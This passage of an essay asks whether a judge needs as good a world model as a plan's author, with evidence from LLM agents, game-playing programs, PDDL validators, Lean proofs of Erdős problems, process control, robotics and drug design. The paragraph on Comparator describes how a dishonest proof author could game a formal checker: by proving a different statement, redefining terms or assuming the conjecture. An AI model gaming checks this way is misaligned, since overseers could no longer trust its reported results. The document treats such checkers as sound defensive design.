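Language models can plan tasks that involve searching databases or using other online services. Most of these services have no exact simulator, but an agent can often try a request and see what comes back. Ganapavarapu and Patel (2026) asked in *MCP-Cosmos* whether a stronger planner could make up for the lack of a separate world model in such tasks.

One study compared two kinds of agent on 24 tasks. The first kind sent requests to the real services and decided what to do next after seeing each reply. The second used a language model as a world model to predict the replies, settled on a complete plan, and then carried it out without revising it. With gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as the planner, the agent without a world model scored 36.1 out of 100 and the best agent with one scored 44.8. With Anthropic's stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6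 as the planner, the agent without a world model scored 56.6 and the best agent with one scored 52.1.

By this measure, a stronger planner could more than make up for having no world model. But it did so partly by making more requests, about 30 per task, compared with fewer than 8 for the agents that planned in advance. Ganapavarapu and Patel added a measure that rewards agents for making few requests and having few of them fail. On the new overall score, the best agent with a world model won, 61.5 to 52.9. Which agent is better depends on how much unnecessary requests matter.

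The comparison doesn't separate prediction from search, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 probably both predicts replies and chooses requests better than gpt-oss-120b. The agent without a separate world model also got exact replies from the real services, an advantage similar to having a simulator. But unlike a simulator, a real service may not let the agent undo an action such as buying a train ticket. Ganapavarapu and Patel leave tools that change or destroy data to future work, and predicting the reply beforehand could help more with such tools.

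### What a judge has to score

The experiments show that the objective can be a third bottleneck, alongside prediction and search, even when everyone agrees on the goal. In the robot experiments, the goal was to open the drawer or put the object in its place, but it was hard to tell from an unfinished task which plan was making progress.

A judge with a complete plan can often avoid this difficulty. Alrasheed and colleagues' five-step planner evaluated 100 candidates in each of three rounds, so it made 1,500 predictions before every step. An expert took about 33 steps to finish a typical job. A judge with a complete list of actions for such a job could simulate it to the end with about 33 predictions and check whether the drawer was open, without any measure of partial progress. Looking that far ahead for every candidate would take the planner too much computation. However, the judge's model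 must stay accurate for the whole job, and a robot that replans at every step has no complete list of actions to check.

If people approve a plan in stages, they lose part of this advantage, because even with perfect predictions a score can be a poor guide to whether a stage leaves the robot in a good position to finish. Approving small steps works best when each stage ends at a point the judge can recognize as progress, like the expert's intermediate targets.

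The claim that a judge must predict as well as the author assumes that the two share an objective. If that objective is bad, a judge that predicts equally well can still misjudge plans. In Singh's two rooms, a judge with the author's model and the original score could reject a route through the door because it seemed to lead away from the goal, and approve one that ended against the wall.

A better objective can also make up for worse predictions. The released version of LeWorldModel predicted less accurately than Singh's version, but it reached 70 percent of the distant goals when the planner scored plans by distances between recovered positions. Singh's version reached 26 percent with the original score. These results come from planners in one toy environment, but a judge who used the same scores to choose between plans would face the same problem.

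## Games, proofs and schedules, where the rules are known

People wrote the rules of chess, formal logic and the delivery puzzles that researchers use to test planning programs. Anyone can copy such rules exactly, so a planner and the judge of its plan can easily share a perfect world model. The planner may still know far more about which plans are worth trying. Whether the judge also needs that knowledge depends on what the judge has to decide.

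### Search and training in Go and Hex

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind presented in 2017, started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. Its neural network learned to match the results of the program's own searches, as MuZero's later did. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, compares the program's strength with and without search after 29 million games. It uses Elo ratings, which predict how often one player will beat another. A player with a 200-point lead should win about 75 percent of the time.

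Without search, the program played whichever move its network considered most probable and reached a rating of 3,055. With five seconds of search before each move, it reached 5,185. The earlier version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015 was rated 3,144, so the network had learned enough from past searches to nearly match that version on its own. Search still added 2,130 points, even though the program knew the rules perfectly in both cases.

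Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much of this search more training can replace. He trained about 200 networks to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens, and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. The rules are the same on every board, so a larger board adds almost nothing new to learn about what a move does. Yet the computation needed to learn perfect play rose about sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and column, or more than 100,000-fold from the smallest board to the largest.

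On the largest board, Jones let networks from different stages of training search between 1 and 512 positions before each move. With ten times as much training computation, a program needed about 15 times less search to play equally well. For example, a program that had to search 150 positions per move would need to search only about 10. This surprised Jones, who had expected that improving play would take much less computation during a game than during training. His explanation is that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

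A program trains once but searches at every move, so the best balance between the two depends on how many games it will play. Let T be the computation spent on training and P the total spent on search over all those games. For a given playing strength, ten times as much training cuts the search needed by a factor of 15, or about 10^1.18, so P is proportional to T^−1.18. T + P is smallest when T = 1.18 × P, which means spending about 54 percent of the computation on training. A program that will play a million games should therefore train for longer and search less at each move than one that will play ten.

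Jones also found that a program with twice as much training computation as its opponent wins about two-thirds of the time. The same happens in a simpler game, in which each player draws random numbers and the highest number wins. A player with 200 draws against an opponent's 100 has drawn 200 of the 300 numbers, and so has a two-thirds chance of having the largest. Jones suggests that a Hex program may in effect be choosing the best of a pool of strategies whose size depends on its computation, but he says the matching odds could be a coincidence.

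### Later results in chess

Training has since replaced a good deal of search in chess. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a network that chooses moves without search and reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 against people in fast online games. In the paper's tournament between programs, Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero, was rated 2,292 with its policy network alone, 2,418 with its value network alone, and 2,858 with 400 simulations per move.

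Better training can even beat search. *CHSM8* (2026) tested a chess model called ChessLFM, whose rating rose by about 310 points when it searched, though each move took about 30 times as long. Two of the paper's own models, trained on recorded games, used only a single pass through their networks and still played slightly better than ChessLFM did with search. The strongest programs combine training with search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings, on a different scale, of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela, both with search.

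More search also changes which move a program prefers. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), each doubling of search added about 81 rating points to a program whose network stayed fixed. With 600 simulations, the program chose the same best move as it did with 10,000 in 72.4 percent of positions. A judge running 600 simulations would therefore prefer a different move from a player running 10,000 in more than a quarter of positions, even with the same rules and network. The player's move isn't necessarily bad in those positions, since two moves can be almost equally good. But the judge can't confirm that it is the best move without doing much of the player's search, because its merits depend on how the opponent could reply.

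### How a program checks a plan

A complete plan with no opponent is much easier to judge. Researchers usually write such planning problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which divides a problem into two files. The *domain file* lists the kinds of objects, the facts that can hold about them, and the available actions. The *task file* gives the particular objects, the starting situation and the goal. In a delivery domain, the action of driving a truck might look like this:

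```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?t - truck ?from ?to - city)
  :precondition (and (at ?t ?from) (connected ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (at ?t ?to) (not (at ?t ?from))))
```

The words with question marks are blanks that a plan fills with particular objects. The truck must be in the first city, and a road must connect the two cities. Afterward, the truck is in the second city and no longer in the first.

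Suppose a truck and a package are both in Paris, a road connects Paris to London, and the goal is to have the package in London. The proposed plan is to load the package, drive to London and unload it. A program called a *validator* checks the plan as follows:

1. It copies the starting facts from the task file.
2. It confirms that the truck and the package are in the same city, then replaces "the package is in Paris" with "the package is in the truck."
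3. It confirms that the truck is in Paris and that the road exists, then moves the truck to London.
4. It confirms that the package is in the truck, then puts the package in London.
5. It confirms that the goal is now among the facts, and accepts the plan.

If the plan had the truck drive before loading, the validator would reject it at the loading step, because the truck would be in London and the package in Paris. The validator wouldn't help find a route, and its check doesn't depend on how the author found one.

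### Language models against planning programs

A reliable validator makes it safe to use plans from an unreliable source. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used a validator called VAL to compare language models with classical planners, which are programs that search for plans in PDDL. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains, including stacking blocks, pushing boxes and delivering packages. Each language model received the two PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had no tools, so it had to keep track of the situation itself. The classical planners had 30 minutes for each task.

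The researchers then replaced every name in the files with a random string and tested the language models again. The table shows how many of the 360 tasks each system solved, using updated results from the paper's 2026 revision. DecStar and Scorpion Maidu won parts of the 2023 International Planning Competition, and LAMA is an older planner that researchers often use for comparison.

| Author of the plans | Ordinary names | Random names |
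|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 |

Random names leave the rules unchanged and make no difference to a classical planner, but GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks with them. Familiar words such as "truck" and "load" presumably suggest which actions are worth trying, or make the rules easier to apply without mistakes. We can't tell which from the scores, because a model fails a task whether it breaks a rule or never finds a way to the goal.

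Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks under random names than under ordinary ones. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognized a well-known puzzle behind the random names, so knowledge from training may have helped. But in the four domains it never recognized, it solved 134 tasks, compared with 141 under ordinary names.

Language models and classical planners are good at different things. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks in a domain with repetitive actions, while the classical planner Scorpion Maidu solved 30. On tasks about planetary rovers, Gemini solved only 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. The classical planners usually need a few seconds on a single processor core, while the language models run on large clusters of specialized chips. The tests don't include newer models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which may well do better.

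Language models can also write programs that plan. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025) compared programs they wrote as policies with programs they wrote as value functions to guide a search. The policies were faster on simple problems, and the searches solved more of the complex ones.

### When only the shortest route will do

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any plan that reached the goal. They call finding the shortest plan a fundamentally harder problem, and classical planners still have a decisive advantage at it. Checking that a plan is the shortest is also harder than checking that it reaches the goal.

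A van that leaves a depot, visits 20 addresses and returns can make its stops in about 2.4 quintillion different orders. If the manager knows the distance between every pair of places and wants a route under 100 kilometers, she can check any proposed route by adding up 21 distances. If customers have also been promised delivery times, finding even one schedule that meets them all can be very hard, but checking a proposed schedule only requires tracking the time at each stop.

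If the manager wants the shortest route, adding up the distances of a proposed route doesn't show that it is the shortest. In 1962, Michael Held and Richard Karp published a method that finds the shortest route without trying every order. For each group of addresses and each possible last stop, it stores the shortest way to visit the whole group, and it uses the results for smaller groups to work out those for larger ones. This takes about 100 million additions for 20 addresses, which is easy for a computer, but about 430 trillion for 40. A judge who has only the proposed route might have to repeat all of this work.

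The author can help by giving the judge a lower limit on the length of any route. Every round trip uses two roads at each place, one to arrive and one to leave, and together they are at least as long as the two shortest roads there. Adding up the roads used at all 21 places counts each road in the trip twice, so no route can be shorter than half the sum of the two shortest distances at each place. If that limit is 94 kilometers and the proposed route is 100, the judge knows after a few hundred comparisons that no other route can save more than 6 kilometers. Many managers would accept that. Closing the remaining gap usually takes a more elaborate argument and a lot more search.

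### Why a weak judge can check a formal proof

The lower limit on the route is a small proof. Mathematicians often need a proof because no single example would settle the question. In the set 3, 5, 6 and 7, no two groups of numbers have the same sum, which a judge can confirm by working out all 15 sums. In 1931, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how small the largest number in such a set can be. He conjectured that there is some fixed fraction c such that the largest number in any such set of n numbers is at least c × 2^n. No single set can disprove this, because a smaller c would always fit that set. A disproof has to rule out every possible c.

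Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) note in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the vast majority of open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, not an object such as a graph or a polynomial that is hard to find but easy to check. Mathematicians normally judge such proofs by reading them, which takes expertise and a lot of time. In one recent test of AI systems, thirty expert referees read 39 submitted proofs, with two or three referees for each. Experts would have to repeat this work for every new system.

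A *proof assistant* such as Lean checks proofs mechanically. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, with a small program called the *kernel* that checks whether every step follows from the rules of logic. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a user writes the numbers as 2k and 2m and gives k + m as half their sum. The kernel then checks that 2k + 2m equals 2(k + m). A proof of a hard theorem may contain a vast number of such steps, but each is simple to check.

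The kernel can't determine which theorem to use next or why an approach might work, so it couldn't have produced the proofs it accepts. It can check them because it has the exact rules and the author has to write out every step. This is a clear counterexample to the claim that only someone as capable as a plan's author can judge the plan. It works because the author's only advantage is in search and in knowing what to try.

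The method also works against a dishonest author. Adamczewski and Bloom used Comparator, a checker designed to catch deliberate cheating. An author might prove a slightly different statement, redefine a term so that the statement becomes trivial, or add the conjecture itself as an assumption. Comparator compares the statement and all its definitions with a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard assumptions, and runs the whole proof through the kernel again. The judge still has to trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment it runs in. Any of these could contain a bug, but a long argument can go wrong in many more ways.

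### Astra and the Erdős problems

*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports how well current AI systems can write such proofs. Epoch AI, a research organization that measures AI progress, tested five models on 68 conjectures. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogs Erdős's problems, chose these as especially interesting and difficult problems among those still unsolved in August 2026. Each model had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

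GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch's meter counted only about half the true cost, and Astra's failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each. Astra also disproved Erdős's conjecture about sets with different sums during this run, but that attempt cost $405, so it didn't count.

Epoch then tried again with larger budgets and different arrangements. Counting all attempts, Astra solved five of the conjectures, including the one about sums, at a total cost of more than $220,000. It solved two of them on every attempt, but two others in only one of three attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom report 172 failed attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures.

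Extra attempts are much safer here than with an imperfect judge, because Comparator almost never accepts a wrong proof. Mathematicians and AI companies have since solved more of the conjectures on the list. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counted 17 solved as of October 29, many of them from a large release by OpenAI.

A formal proof is easy for the judge to check but can take the author much more work to write. When an OpenAI model disproved another famous conjecture by Erdős, the ordinary proof was 18 pages long, and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines. Most of those lines were needed because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had yet written in Lean. A judge who accepts only formal proofs will therefore reject some correct arguments that their authors don't have the resources to formalize.

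### Proofs that nobody has formalized

In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, to which it had given about 4,000 problems. Many of the proofs had no formal check. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) puts the share of main results with a Lean version at about 42 percent. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI acknowledged that proofs without a formal check may contain errors. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others.

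When a proof has no Lean version, readers have to look for such mistakes themselves. Choosing the best of thousands of attempts can also favor proofs whose mistakes are hard to notice. A formal check largely removes this problem because it rejects any proof with a false step, however convincing.

### What the rules leave out

The kernel confirms that a formal statement follows from the rules, but a person has to decide whether that statement is the one they meant. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an AI system answered a question by Erdős about the "density" of a set, roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to it. That share may settle to one value as the numbers grow, or keep moving between a higher value and a lower one. The system disproved the claim for sets whose share settles and proved it for the higher value, but the question is still open for the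 lower value. All these results could be formally correct, and only someone who knows the subject can say which of them answers Erdős's question.

People had already formalized 50 of the 68 conjectures in a public library, and an automated process translated the other 18. Bloom read each translated statement to make sure it matched the original problem. This check takes far less work than checking a million-line proof, but it still needs a mathematician. It matters even more when the author of a proof also writes the formal statement.

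A formal check doesn't establish whether a result is new or important. OpenAI published ten results in August 2026 and reported in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its model wrote a Lean proof for each. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Lean checks only whether a proof is correct, so it couldn't have caught this.

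Plans have the same weakness, often with more serious results. The delivery domain above doesn't include fuel, so the validator would accept a plan that sends the truck across a desert as long as the file lists a road. Rerunning the check wouldn't reveal the problem. Someone who knows about trucks has to notice that fuel is missing. Adding a rule for it is easy, but the rule depends on how much fuel the truck burns when fully loaded, which has to be measured.

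## Machines and molecules, where the dynamics must be learned

To find out how much fuel a loaded truck burns, someone has to drive it and measure. Most of what a planner needs to know about a refinery, a robot's grip or a disease must also be learned from observation, because the rules aren't given in advance. In these domains, the search is often a standard calculation, while the world model can take months or years to build, so this is where prediction is most likely to be the hard part of planning.

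### What an industrial model costs

In *Towards a Low Cost and High Performance MPC*, Zhu and Patwardhan describe a controller for a crude oil unit at the Ras Tanura refinery in Saudi Arabia. It adjusts 18 inputs, such as valve positions, to manage 35 measured quantities. At every control interval, this kind of controller solves linear and quadratic programs, which are optimization problems for which reliable commercial solvers exist.

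The world model is much more work. It describes how each measured quantity responds over time to each input that affects it, and engineers learn this by moving the inputs slightly and recording what happens. The unit took two hours to settle after a change, so testing one input at a time would have taken an estimated two to three weeks. The engineers instead moved all the inputs at once, with the controller still running, and finished in 4.5 days. By then they rated 51 percent of the 169 relationships in the model good or very good, up from 26 percent of 124 after the first day.

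The model they were replacing was less than five years old, but changes to the plant had made it inaccurate. *Model life extension for continuous process* (2023) calls this kind of re-identification essential to maintaining MPC.

Gevers writes in *Identification for Control* (2005) that people often estimate that modeling accounts for 75 percent of the cost of an advanced control project, but cites no measurement. In *Recent Advances and Challenges in Process Identification*, Jørgensen and Lee put it at up to 80 or 90 percent of the cost and time of designing a control system, also without a source.

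The usual figure for buildings is 70 percent. *Model-Predictive Control for Non-Domestic Buildings* (Rockett and Hathway, 2017) traces it to *Model predictive control for buildings* (Henze, 2013), which reported on a workshop in Montreal in June 2011. Some of the about 80 researchers there estimated 70 percent. *Practical Factors of Envelope Model Setup and Their Effects* (Blum, Arendt and colleagues, 2019) later gave 70 to 75 percent, citing earlier work.

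The practitioners who gave these figures know the work well, and I know of no estimate that puts modeling at a small share. But the figures, including the 75 percent, are estimates rather than measurements, and some may repeat others.

A component's share of the budget is also weak evidence of whether it limits the planner's performance. Solvers look cheap partly because other people spent decades developing them and every plant can use the same ones, whereas a model of one refinery is of little use at another. Backx addressed performance more directly in 2002, writing about industrial MPC. He attributed limits on how far controllers can reduce unwanted variation to their prediction models, and the limits of those models to how engineers test plants.

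### Choosing a model that is easy to search

Engineers also choose models that keep the search easy. A radiator's heat output depends on the water flow multiplied by the drop in water temperature. A planner that controls both has to optimize a product of two unknowns, and a solver can get stuck on a plan that is better than similar plans but not the best. Rockett and Hathway explain that researchers usually avoid this by planning in terms of heat delivered, which makes the problem linear, and working out the water flow and temperature afterward.

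This simplification can exclude good plans. Running a boiler at full power for short periods may use less fuel than running it continuously at low efficiency, even if both deliver the same total heat. A controller that minimizes total heat rates them equally. Some modeling work is therefore needed just to keep the search easy.

Blum and colleagues simulated the cooling of a one-room building under changing electricity prices, and found that costs differed by up to 20 percent between the best and worst models. One of the main causes was the fitting program's starting guess for the model's parameters. Fitting a model is itself a search, and a bad starting point can lead to a bad model.

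In *Deep Koopman Economic Model Predictive Control of a Pasteurisation Unit* (2025), replacing a model from a standard identification method with a learned one cut the total cost of running the unit by about a third, from 8.207 to 5.542 on the paper's scale. Half of the saving came from wasting less material. The learned model uses a neural network to describe the unit in variables that make its behavior approximately linear, which also keeps the optimization manageable.

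### Why feedback makes up for a rough model

Gevers gives an example of a model that predicts very badly but still works well in a controller. The example can describe a leaking tank. When the water is y meters deep, the leak lowers it at y meters per hour, and a pump raises it at u meters per hour. The engineer's model leaves out the leak.

Suppose the pump runs at a steady 1 meter per hour. The real level settles at 1 meter, but the model predicts that after ten hours the water will be 10 meters higher than it started.

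Now suppose a controller measures the level continuously and sets the pump to K times the shortfall from a target of 1 meter. With K = 50, the level settles at 1 meter in the model and at 50/51, or about 0.98, meters in the real tank. The real tank's transfer function is 1/(s + 1) and the model's is 1/s. With feedback they become K/(s + 1 + K) and K/(s + K), and the extra 1 matters less as K grows. The controller doesn't need a model of the leak, because it measures the drop in level and pumps harder.

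MPC benefits in a similar way because it replans from new measurements. If a model's rate of change for some quantity is off by at most e per hour, and the controller measures that quantity every T hours, the prediction can drift by at most about e × T between measurements. Near the target level, the model that omits the leak is off by about 1 meter per hour. Measuring every minute keeps the error below 2 centimeters, but with one measurement a day the tank could run almost dry.

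Slow systems therefore tolerate some model error. *Development and Experimental Evaluation of Grey-Box Models* (2019) argues that MPC for heating and cooling needs only a sufficiently accurate model, because the controller gets new information at every step. *SINDy with Control* (2021), a tutorial on fitting simple equations to data, calls finding a suitable model the major challenge of MPC, but reports that simple learned models can do nearly as well as a full nonlinear one.

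Feedback helps only if the controller detects an error while it is still small enough to correct, and has the means to correct it. The cart with worn brakes failed the second condition, because the error was detected too late for the cart to stop. A pasteurizer can meet both conditions for one kind of mistake but not for another. If milk leaves the heater too cool, a valve can send it back to be heated again, but if the milk is scorched, no later action will make it drinkable, even though the next measurement will reveal the damage.

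Data is most useful for judging a plan when it comes from conditions close to those in the plan. Gevers describes a simulated experiment on how strongly a controller can react before it makes a system unstable. The true limit was 2.2. An engineer who collected 1,000 measurements without a controller running, and wanted to be 95 percent sure of staying stable, could on average go only up to 1.36. With the same number of measurements taken while a controller was running, the average was 2.04. An engineer with only the first set of data would therefore reject many good controllers that could be safely approved using the second.

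### Operators who borrow the model

An outside judge can often obtain an industrial controller's model easily, because the model is a computer file. Confirming that it matches the plant is harder. Records of normal operation are easy to get, but Blum and colleagues point out that buildings tend to follow the same schedule every day, so their records are of little use for predicting what would happen under a different one. In the refinery, a full test took 4.5 days, plus a day or two of preparation.

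Henze describes building operators who judged a plan they would not have made themselves. They had always run all three chillers in a large downtown Chicago building on hot August afternoons. An MPC system with a detailed model astonished them by finding a way to manage with two. Once they trusted the model, they asked to use it to explore other changes, including which chillers to buy.

The Chicago operators didn't have to predict as well as the planner beforehand, because they could watch the building for an afternoon and, presumably, switch on the third chiller if it got too warm. Someone judging an irreversible plan can't build up trust this way. The operators also had a good reason to borrow the model rather than build their own, since Blum and colleagues say MPC has not yet spread widely in buildings because of the effort of setting up and calibrating models.

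### A robot hand and a solved puzzle

Yudkowsky used the Rubik's Cube as an example of a problem where search is hard. By 2019, existing software could do that search. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, OpenAI used Kociemba's algorithm, a standard method, to decide which face to turn next. The hard part was turning the face with a five-fingered robot hand without dropping the cube.

Nobody had an accurate model of how those fingers would slide and press against the cube. OpenAI trained a neural network policy in a simulator and varied the friction, the cube's size and many other properties, so that the policy would learn to adapt to physics it hadn't been trained on. A program widened the range of variation as the policy improved.

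The researchers then tested the policy on a real robot hand. The hardest scrambles required 43 successful steps, each a turn of one face or of the whole cube. A policy trained with manually chosen ranges averaged about two steps before failing. The best policy, trained for much longer and with automatically widened ranges, averaged about 27. In ten trials, it completed at least half the steps six times and all of them twice, giving the reported success rates of 60 and 20 percent.

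Both policies used the same algorithm for choosing turns, so improving it would not have helped. The improvement came from handling contact better. This is strong evidence that physics was the obstacle, but it isn't a clean test of prediction, because the policy learned to act in the simulator and didn't use an explicit world model to plan its finger movements.

Checking the two parts of the plan also takes very different resources. Anyone can check a list of turns with a few lines of code. A judge could have tested the finger movements in a copy of OpenAI's simulator, but OpenAI didn't trust that simulator to match reality. Watching ten attempts by the real hand was a better test than any available model, and dropping a cube does no harm.

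### Robots on unfamiliar tasks

Robots have since become much better at tasks they can practice. The robotics company Physical Intelligence reported in *A VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025) that training a robot on its own attempts and on human corrections more than doubled the rate at which it completed some of its hardest tasks, and roughly halved its failures. The tasks included making espresso and folding laundry.

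Unfamiliar tasks are harder. In *World Action Planner*, Zhang, Huang and Du (2026) tested a robot arm on putting a can into a basket without showing it how. An AI system that interprets images proposed a movement, and a learned video model predicted what would happen. If the video showed the can hitting the basket's rim, the AI system raised the arm's path. It then compared the predicted results of several nearby positions and chose one.

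The arm succeeded in 65 percent of 40 trials, compared with 10 percent for the same planner without a world model. Two leading robot policies that learn by imitation never succeeded. The researchers adapted the video model to the task using only ten failed attempts, all with one of the two cans. Failed attempts are useless as examples to imitate, but they still show how the can and the basket move.

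Zhang and colleagues give a theoretical version of this argument. If many tasks share the same physics, one observed movement improves the plans for all of them, while an expert's demonstration may help with only one. This advantage requires enough tasks and a way to score the results of a new task without first learning its objective.

Their simulated experiments also show that search still matters. They compared their planner with an earlier one that received exact predictions from the simulator.

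| Planner and source of predictions | Combined tasks | New layouts | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier planner, 16 candidates, simulator | 46% | 50% | 76% |
| New planner, 1 candidate, learned model | 58% | 66% | 65% |
| New planner, 6 candidates, learned model | 72% | 82% | 78% |

On the first two kinds of task, choosing good candidates helped more than perfect prediction. The earlier planner sampled movements and often repeated the same mistake, while the new one used a predicted failure to decide what to change. The experiment doesn't show how much the new planner would gain from the simulator, so we can't tell whether prediction or the choice of candidates now limits it.

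In the error analysis by Zhang and colleagues, the loss from searching too coarsely shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), where N is the number of candidates and d is the number of quantities the planner chooses. For a position in three dimensions, halving this loss takes eight times as many candidates. Adding candidates doesn't reduce the losses from the world model's errors or from misjudging its predictions, which are separate terms.

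An outside judge with a similar robot could collect ten attempts and adapt a video model in much the same way. This is more work than copying a file, but still practical. The judge may prefer to try the plan on the robot itself, unless spilling the can's contents would be a problem.

### What a better drug test is worth

In drug discovery, a wrong prediction can go unnoticed for ten years. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) try to explain why the inflation-adjusted cost of developing each new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, even though chemists and biologists became enormously faster at making and testing molecules.

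They model drug discovery as a series of decisions made with imperfect tests:

1. Each candidate has a true clinical value, which nobody can see at the start, and a score on each test. A test might measure how tightly a molecule binds to a protein, or whether it helps a sick mouse.
2. True values and scores follow bell curves and are correlated. The correlation between a test's score and the clinical outcome in people is the test's *predictive validity*.
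3. The laboratory keeps the candidates that score above some threshold.
4. The model then gives the probability that a candidate that passes would really succeed in patients.

Scannell and Bosley find that when successes are rare, a change of 0.1 in predictive validity can offset a tenfold or even hundredfold change in the number of candidates a laboratory can test. Many people in the industry would consider a change of 0.1 small or impossible to detect.

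The earlier formula for choosing the highest-scoring of n plans, r × m(n), gives results of a similar size. The table shows how many candidates a laboratory needs for the highest-scoring one to be equally good on average.

| Candidates tested at r = 0.5 | Candidates needed at r = 0.6 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 175 | 6-fold |
| 10,000 | about 900 | 11-fold |
| 1,000,000 | about 23,000 | 43-fold |

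The better test helps more in larger searches, and a loss of validity has an even larger effect. If r falls from 0.5 to 0.4, a laboratory that used to test 10,000 candidates would need to test nearly 800,000 to do as well.

In antibiotic discovery, a slow test can beat a fast one. In the early 1930s, Gerhard Domagk tested dyes on infected mice and found that one dye, Prontosil, cured them. A faster test on bacteria alone would have missed it, because Prontosil works only after the body has broken it down. *Drugs for Bad Bugs* (Payne, Gwynn and colleagues, 2007) describes 67 large screens that GlaxoSmithKline ran against individual bacterial proteins between 1995 and 2001. The screens used libraries of hundreds of thousands of compounds and produced five promising leads.

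Scannell and Bosley suggest that a test that predicts well leads to good drugs, after which there is less reason to keep studying that disease. The diseases still being studied are those without good tests, so the average validity of tests falls even as technology improves. This is plausible, but they don't prove it. Stricter regulation and competition from good existing drugs could also explain part of the rise in costs.

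Their model also depends on a correlation that is very hard to measure. Estimating a correlation of 0.5 to within 0.1, with 95 percent confidence, would require clinical results for about 220 compounds, and few tests have nearly that many. Companies also rarely give people compounds that scored badly, so the available results leave out much of the range of scores.

For many diseases, nobody has a good world model, so someone judging an early drug candidate can't buy or copy one. The company proposing the drug usually doesn't have one either. Its scientists may know much more chemistry than the judge but have only a slightly better idea of whether patients will recover.

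### Proteins that bind on the first try

Designing a protein that sticks to another protein is a much narrower problem, and a better predictor has made it much easier. Designers used to make thousands of proteins for each target, and usually fewer than one in a hundred worked. In *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning*, Bennett, Coventry and colleagues (2023) used AlphaFold 2 and a similar program to check whether each design would fold as intended and bind in the intended place. Keeping only the designs that passed raised the success rate nearly tenfold. Scannell and Bosley describe the same effect, and in this field researchers can get laboratory results within weeks.

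BindCraft, which Pacesa, Nickel and colleagues presented in *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (2025), uses the predictor for the search as well:

1. The program starts with the target's structure and a rough sequence for the new protein.
2. AlphaFold 2 predicts how the two would fit together.
3. The program uses gradients to find changes to the sequence that would improve the predicted fit, and repeats this many times.
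4. A second network rewrites the parts of the protein that don't touch the target, to make it more stable and soluble.
5. A version of AlphaFold 2 that was trained only on single proteins predicts the structure again. The program discards designs that do badly in this prediction or on physical measures.

A search that follows gradients can easily exploit a predictor's mistakes, so the last step checks the designs with a version of the predictor that the search didn't use. The two versions learned from much of the same data and may share errors, but the check evidently helps. Across 12 targets, the share of laboratory-tested designs that bound to their target ranged from 10 to 100 percent and averaged 46.3 percent.

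Other success rates reported in 2025 are lower. The company Chai Discovery reported in *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* that about 16 percent of its designed antibodies bound their targets. It tested at most 20 designs for each of 52 targets and found at least one that bound for half of them. Antibodies are harder to design than the small proteins BindCraft makes. Overath, Rygaard and colleagues, in *Predicting Experimental Success in De Novo Binder Design*, collected results for 3,766 designs against 15 targets and found that 11.6 percent had worked. These rates depend heavily on the target and on what a laboratory counts as binding, so comparing them doesn't show which method is better.

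An outside judge can get the predictor almost for free, because DeepMind has released AlphaFold 2 and anyone with a suitable graphics card can run it. But AlphaFold 2 learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures that laboratories have worked out over half a century. The archive's managers estimate that replacing it would cost about $100,000 per structure, or more than $20 billion in total. LeCun's view that good world models are scarce fits the years before 2021 well, but once one existed, thousands of judges could share it.

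Protein designs still need a laboratory test, since even a good filter lets through many that fail. But the test is small, and a failed protein wastes only the money spent making it.

### From a good molecule to a working drug

Binding to a target is only an early test in Scannell and Bosley's sense, and it doesn't show whether blocking that target will help a patient. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues (2024) found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had succeeded in phase I trials, which mainly test safety. That rate was well above the historical average. In phase II, where researchers get their first good evidence of whether a drug works, four of ten succeeded, which is about average.

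Ten drugs are too few to support a firm conclusion, and most of them came from methods older than those above. But the pattern is what one would expect if AI has improved predictions about molecules much more than predictions about diseases. A more thorough search for molecules won't help much if the disease doesn't depend on the target.

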